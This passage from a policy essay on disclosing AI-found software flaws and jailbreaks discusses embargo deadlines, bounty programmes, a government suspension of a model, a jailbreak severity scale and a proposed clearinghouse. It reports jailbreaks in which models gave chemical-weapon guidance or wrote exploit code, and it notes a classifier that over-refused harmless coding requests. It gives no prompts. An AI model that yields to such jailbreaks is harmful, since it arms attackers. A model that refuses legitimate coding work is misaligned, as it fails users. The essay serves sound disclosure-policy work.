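If a flaw is still unpatched on day 90, publishing the details gives it to attackers 30 to 120 days before an open-weight model might have found it. Accepting that risk makes the deadline believable. Under Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws, the details would come out 90 to 180 days early. Anthropic justifies the shorter deadline by citing rediscovery, but the open-weight lag alone doesn't justify a deadline as short as 30 days. The better reasons are that people with closed models may find the flaw sooner and that the threat of publication makes vendors hurry.

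The timeline overstates how long a delay stays useful, because the lag starts when the model becomes available, whereas an embargo starts when somebody reports a flaw. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 120 days ended on 5 August and 210 days on 3 November. If Anthropic found a flaw with the model and reported it in July, the 90-day deadline fell in October, weeks after GLM-5.3 became public.

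Only about 12% of the flaws that Claude models found and Anthropic had reported by November had a known patch, so many of the flaws Claude models found have outlasted the time open-weight models take to catch up, or soon will. That time had already passed for flaws from April that nobody had fixed, so they were no longer protected.

The 168-day head start in Landolt and colleagues' model would outlast a lag of 120 days by 48 days.

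If a migration takes four years (1,461 days), the lag covers only the first 8% to 14% of the wait. Suppose nobody could rediscover the weakness until open-weight models caught up, and that others then found it at a constant rate of 5% a month. The chance of it staying unknown for all four years would be between 11% and 13%, only slightly higher than the 9% chance without any lag.

Still, a few months can be enough for organisations that act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. That period ends 207 days after their joint statement, just inside the longest lag. Most of the internet will take far longer, so it makes sense to start with the systems whose failure would do the most damage.

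### Is a head start of a few months worth having?

Uren thinks trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer by improving the security of government and private systems, instead of demanding strong safeguards or banning exports of models. He also points out that the same request can come from a criminal or from someone with permission to test a system, so the request alone often doesn't show whether a model should refuse it.

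He is probably right that open-weight models will spread. But his remedy takes time, as he admits when he calls it "a heavy lift", and delaying the details of an unpatched flaw gives defenders some of that time. His argument is also about access to models rather than details of particular flaws, so a person can agree with his forecast and still see no reason to give those models' users a list of unfixed flaws.

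In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible change. A wave of critical flaws in popular software followed, and some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes that software companies now face.

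He also fairly points out that the exploit in the Firefox experiment is only one step in an attack. Somebody still has to set up the web page and get people to visit it, which helps explain why a new exploit doesn't immediately become a disaster.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened if the weights had come out in April, because defenders had used the months in between to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during their early access. With an April release, attackers could have looked for those flaws before anyone had started fixing them. It is equally possible that attackers would have been slow to use the model and that the head start prevented little. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2.

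AISI treats the lag as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others have similar abilities without the same safeguards. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a capability will eventually spread, and what defenders do before then matters most. This view shares most of Uren's forecast but leads to a different conclusion about the months before it comes true.

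This seems the better view for flaws that somebody is fixing. Four months is plenty of time to patch a browser, and the patch removes the flaw permanently, so a later model can't help an attacker find it. The case is much weaker for a flaw that is still waiting to be fixed. Finding 10,000 vulnerabilities doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them, and open-weight models catch up just as quickly when a maintainer has no time to read the report.

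The value of withholding also depends on how much searching it forces an attacker to do. Publishing the details of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw before a patch would have saved an attacker a search that cost Anthropic nearly $20,000. AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 a run with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and if prices keep falling, the saving will shrink. Withholding will then do less to deter a well-funded group, which could afford the search anyway, but it may still stop people who don't have the money or patience to run a model a thousand times.

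## Who decides when the details come out?

No single body has the authority to end an embargo on a finding about AI. The finder, the developer of the affected model, an outside coordinator, a journal or conference, or a government may decide. They have different information and different reasons to hurry or keep quiet. If whoever is in charge does nothing, the details come out when there is a deadline but stay secret permanently when release requires consent.

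| Who decides | What they know best | What they gain from speed | What they gain from silence | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | How the attack works and how hard it was to find | Credit, and pressure on the developer | A bounty, and less legal risk | The details stay secret until someone else finds them |
| Affected developer | Whether a fix works and whether anyone is trying the attack | A reputation for fixing problems | Less bad publicity and fewer lawsuits | Secrecy if the finder needs consent, publication if there is a deadline |
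| Outside coordinator | Which other developers have the same problem | Pressure on slow developers | Developers' cooperation | Developers that nobody else has warned stay exposed |
| Journal or conference | What expert reviewers think of the work | A complete paper that others can repeat | Less blame if someone misuses it | The authors can post the paper themselves |
| Government | What spies and criminals are doing | Better protection for the public and its own systems | Continued use of the flaw for spying | The others decide, unless officials have classified the details |

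Finders often have no good option. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply. Publishing the method would have helped attackers, but keeping quiet would have put no pressure on the company. Ten months after the email, Barton-Cooper and Gleave named the company and disclosed that the jailbreak existed, which applies some pressure without revealing the method.

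The developer has the best evidence about when publication would be safe, because it can test a fix and search its records for people using the technique, but it also has the most to lose. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer's written record of a risk might help people who sue the developer prove negligence, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge a report at all. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. Even with those contacts, FAR.AI has found that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. This is FAR.AI's side of these disputes, but it is consistent with the developers' incentives.

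Editors are poorly placed to decide when the details come out. Their reviewers can judge the science but rarely know how far a developer has got with a fix, and conferences publish on their own schedules. Reviewers also tend to want more detail, as those at *Science* did with the Paraphrase paper. A journal can't enforce an embargo by itself, since authors can put a rejected paper online the same day. The editors who received the H5N1 papers waited for a government board's advice, but that delay depended on the authors and journals all cooperating.

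### How AI developers decide now

Most AI companies have no published rule for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found that only 18% of 264 AI vendors mentioned AI-specific problems in their disclosure policies. Of the 264, 46 explained how they handle reports of these problems, 115 accepted reports of flaws without mentioning AI, and 103 either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

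Even a policy that covers AI may not specify when a researcher can publish. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 56% had a section on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. The two groups differed much more on legal protection. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included a promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, compared with 18% of the others.

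Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, a small sample, eight excluded them. By contrast, all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned ways to copy a company's model. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors take copying seriously because their intellectual property is at stake.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they are hard to fix and affect only the user's own session. The second reason is reasonable for a rude answer but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon, because that harm happens outside the session.

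The study's data end in August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since added or changed programmes. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer five biology safety questions without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants must still apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

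| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | When the finder may publish | Telling other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
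| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Once the timing is agreed with Anthropic | Allowed |
| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | Researchers who follow its rules | Yes | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks | No rule for jailbreaks | No rule for jailbreaks |

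Some of the secrecy in the weapons programmes makes sense. In one bounty, Anthropic asked researchers to attack classifiers that it hadn't yet deployed, and publishing the results would have let attackers prepare before the launch. But the researchers must stay silent even after the classifiers are in use and the company has fixed the weaknesses, when that reason no longer applies.

Even the critics, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, would let an agreement keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, and to tell governments and other affected developers in the meantime. The public could learn from these general descriptions how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies respond, with little risk to safety. Permanently banning them seems to protect only a company's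 reputation.

Strict agreements can also drive finders away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. Many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that finders may publish vulnerabilities if a vendor makes legal threats or goes back on its commitments, and they cite an independent researcher who recently published six in Microsoft products.

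They write that outside the bounties there is no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's help centre describes a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks of this kind, and its security programme gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks. However, Rivasseau found that having an address to write to doesn't guarantee an answer.

Anthropic also restricts disclosure of flaws in its own systems more tightly than disclosure of flaws in other organisations' software. It aims to publish the flaws its models find in others' software after a deadline of 30 or 45 days. It supports outsiders' right to publish flaws they find in its systems, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it confirms in writing, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. The company could remove this inconsistency by accepting the deadline it imposes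 on others.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure, although anyone who finds a jailbreak must still agree with Anthropic on when to publish the details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than weapons jailbreaks because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. The timing supports their view, because Anthropic announced the programme on the day the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5.

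### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only selected security partners could use Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

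According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had to work out which report they meant. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models.

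The government's side is known mostly second-hand. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that researchers at several other companies had also broken the safeguards. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". In this account, the Commerce Department used export controls after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. No government had used them this way on an AI model before.

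The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

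If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and the suspension did little for security. But the evidence comes from the company whose product was off the market, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the withheld prompt and the list of vulnerabilities. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show whether the tests are right either, because officials may have concluded that the danger had been small or that the new classifier had dealt with it. An independent body with access to the report could have told the public which explanation was correct without publishing the prompt.

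Keeping the details from the public was probably justified while Anthropic was building the classifier, but withholding them from Anthropic was unjustified, because the company needed them to fix the problem and the government imposed the penalty before putting its evidence in writing.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic drew the lesson that companies and governments needed a shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

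- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

A jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but can't lower it.

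Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Finding the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner now detects it.

A jailbreak's score can therefore fall as other models catch up, and that drop could help decide when to end an embargo. A developer might promise to publish the details once a jailbreak falls to CJS-0. The developer would first have to check that the technique didn't also work on a newer model, where the gain might be much larger.

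The discoverability score is more troublesome because a technique scores zero if it is "kept confidential by a trusted reporter". A finder can therefore lower a jailbreak's severity by keeping quiet or raise it by publishing. If companies fix severe problems first, a discreet finder may wait longer for a fix. The rule also doesn't account for rediscovery, since one person's silence doesn't make a simple technique hard for others to find. It would be better to score how hard the search was and record separately who knows about the technique.

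By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, since other models could do the same things. The government evidently thought it was worse. A common scale doesn't resolve that kind of disagreement unless both sides accept the scorer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. Any decision to overrule the expert would need approval from the company's leaders and would appear in published statistics.

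CNAS wants two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise public disclosure. This would have helped in June, when there was no agreed process for checking the claim. But CNAS sets no deadline for authorising disclosure. If officials never answered, the details would stay secret, and keeping and using secrets is part of the NSA's work.

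### When the government has its own reasons for secrecy

US agencies find or buy software flaws that the vendors don't know about. They can report a flaw so the vendor can fix it, or keep it secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. Keeping it secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. The agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake.

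The White House published the current charter for this process in November 2017. Under the charter, a board from intelligence, military and civilian agencies decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The board considers how widely people use the affected product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is to the government. The NSA provides the secretariat. Every year, the board reviews its decisions to keep flaws secret. Agreements with outside parties, such as a company that sold the government a flaw, can limit what the government discloses.

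Anthropic quotes the government as believing that telling the vendor about a flaw is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases". Critics doubt that agencies act on this. Before the charter appeared, Fortune (2016) reported that civil liberties groups wanted the government to review every flaw individually, publish regular reports and disclose all flaws after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, who had both worked for intelligence agencies, called this a terrible idea. They argued that US hacking operations already faced restrictions that adversaries' did not, and that the process added to the disadvantage.

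Soghoian takes the opposite view. He writes that the process was meant to weigh secrecy against safety but that "the scales are tilted". The NSA's role partly supports this, because the agency benefits from unreported flaws and also helps run the process for reporting them. Neither side can prove its case in public, though, since the best evidence would be a list of the flaws the government has kept and what it did with them.

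AI probably strengthens the case for disclosing software flaws. A flaw is worth keeping secret only while others are unlikely to find it, and RAND's low estimate of rediscovery dates from before AI tools could search software on a large scale. A June 2026 paper described in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes growing tension between attack and defence as the United States and China gain AI systems that find flaws. The paper calls for governments, vendors and the operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate disclosure nationally and internationally.

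Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about the encryption weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI reported them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA did know, the two companies' separate discoveries would be a strong reason to reconsider keeping the weaknesses secret. The process wasn't designed for cases where companies discover the weaknesses and the NSA then asks them to limit their research.

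California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report serious safety incidents to state officials, but neither law requires them to publish the technical details. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has used it to do harm would probably not count as such an incident.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

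At present the finder has to work out whom to tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this instead. It would:

1. accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it has checked
2. grade each jailbreak against a standard agreed with the developers
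3. tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix
4. help the finder publish when the embargo ends, and pay a bounty funded by the developers

It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. No developer could keep a finding secret indefinitely just by withholding consent.

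Some of the infrastructure for delayed release already exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. The systems' forms had seven to 53 questions, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little sign that developers shared what they learned with competitors. After consulting 49 experts, the researchers built a free reporting tool that starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports involving such material follow a separate route because possessing the evidence may itself be illegal.

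For everything else, FLARE-AI requires as few as six answers and produces a report that computers can also read. The finder can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, including CERT/CC. The tool doesn't store the report on a central server. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a first step towards a clearinghouse. CERT/CC, which helped develop the tool, already knows how to coordinate a fix among many companies.

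FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't set an embargo. Its recipients have different rules about what they publish, and some are public databases of AI incidents. If a finder sent a working jailbreak to five developers and one of these databases, the database might reveal it before the developers had fixed it. Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the finder had published the details or was about to, although recipients consider that critical when deciding which reports to handle first. A shared report should carry a publication date that every recipient accepts before seeing the details.

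The obvious objection to a clearinghouse is that more people would know the details. Suppose each organisation that receives them has an independent 1% chance of leaking them during the embargo. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and with 30 it is 26%. The true chance per organisation could be much higher or lower, but leaks do happen, as Jeremy Stanley's open-source projects found.

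But telling only one developer leaves the others unable to prepare. If ten companies' models share a weakness, a 9.6% chance of an early leak is easier to accept than nine companies learning of the jailbreak when the public does. The *Whisper Leak* researchers told 28 providers and still published on their own timetable. A clearinghouse could also send the working prompt only to developers who need it for a fix, and give officials only the severity rating and the names of the affected models.

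Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not keeping the reports. A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and hosts shared data for training classifiers would have to keep them, so it would need strong security and should delete working prompts once it no longer needs them.

The other objection is that developers may refuse to take part. Use of FLARE-AI is voluntary, and for some companies it sends the report to an official email address. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI went that way and was not answered. A developer worried about lawsuits might be even less willing to join a system that records when it learned of a problem. If developers pay for the bounties, they could also threaten to withdraw the money when they dislike a decision.

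A clearinghouse wouldn't need everyone's consent, however. CERT/CC's deadline applies even to vendors that don't respond, and a jailbreak clearinghouse could also publish an unresponsive developer's name, the type of jailbreak and its severity. It should be more careful about publishing the prompt, because that would put the public at risk for the developer's failure to respond. If the model is open-weight, the clearinghouse could at least warn companies that run it for customers.

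### Automatic expiry or case-by-case judgement

A fixed date takes effect without anyone having to act, even if the developer is too busy to answer an email or too embarrassed to agree to publicity. It also takes little work to run, which is partly why Project Zero has moved further towards fixed dates. A finder with a firm date also has less reason to lose patience and publish early.

But a fixed date applies however dangerous the details are. Suppose a universal jailbreak reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon, and the developer has tried hard but has no fix by day 90. Publishing the prompt just because the deadline has arrived would be reckless. Someone judging each case can consider how severe the problem is, how close the fix is and whether others already know. But that person needs good information and no stake in the outcome, and can easily postpone a difficult decision,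 especially when there is no review date, as with the Paraphrase data.

Anthropic's policy for software flaws sets a deadline that applies unless the company decides there is a compelling security reason to depart from it. That seems right, because someone has to justify more delay rather than publication. Anthropic can be reasonably impartial about flaws in other organisations' software, but a developer shouldn't have the same power over a jailbreak of its own model, so an outside coordinator would have to approve any extension.

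The four layers of a finding can also have different rules. Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak to a clearinghouse on 1 March, and the clearinghouse gives five affected developers 45 days to respond. By 15 April, four have blocked it and the fifth asks for more time. The clearinghouse could announce that day that the jailbreak exists and name the models it affected. It could give the fifth developer until 29 April before publishing an outline of the technique. The prompt itself would stay restricted. The clearinghouse would reconsider every six months and publish its reason each time it decided not to release the prompt.
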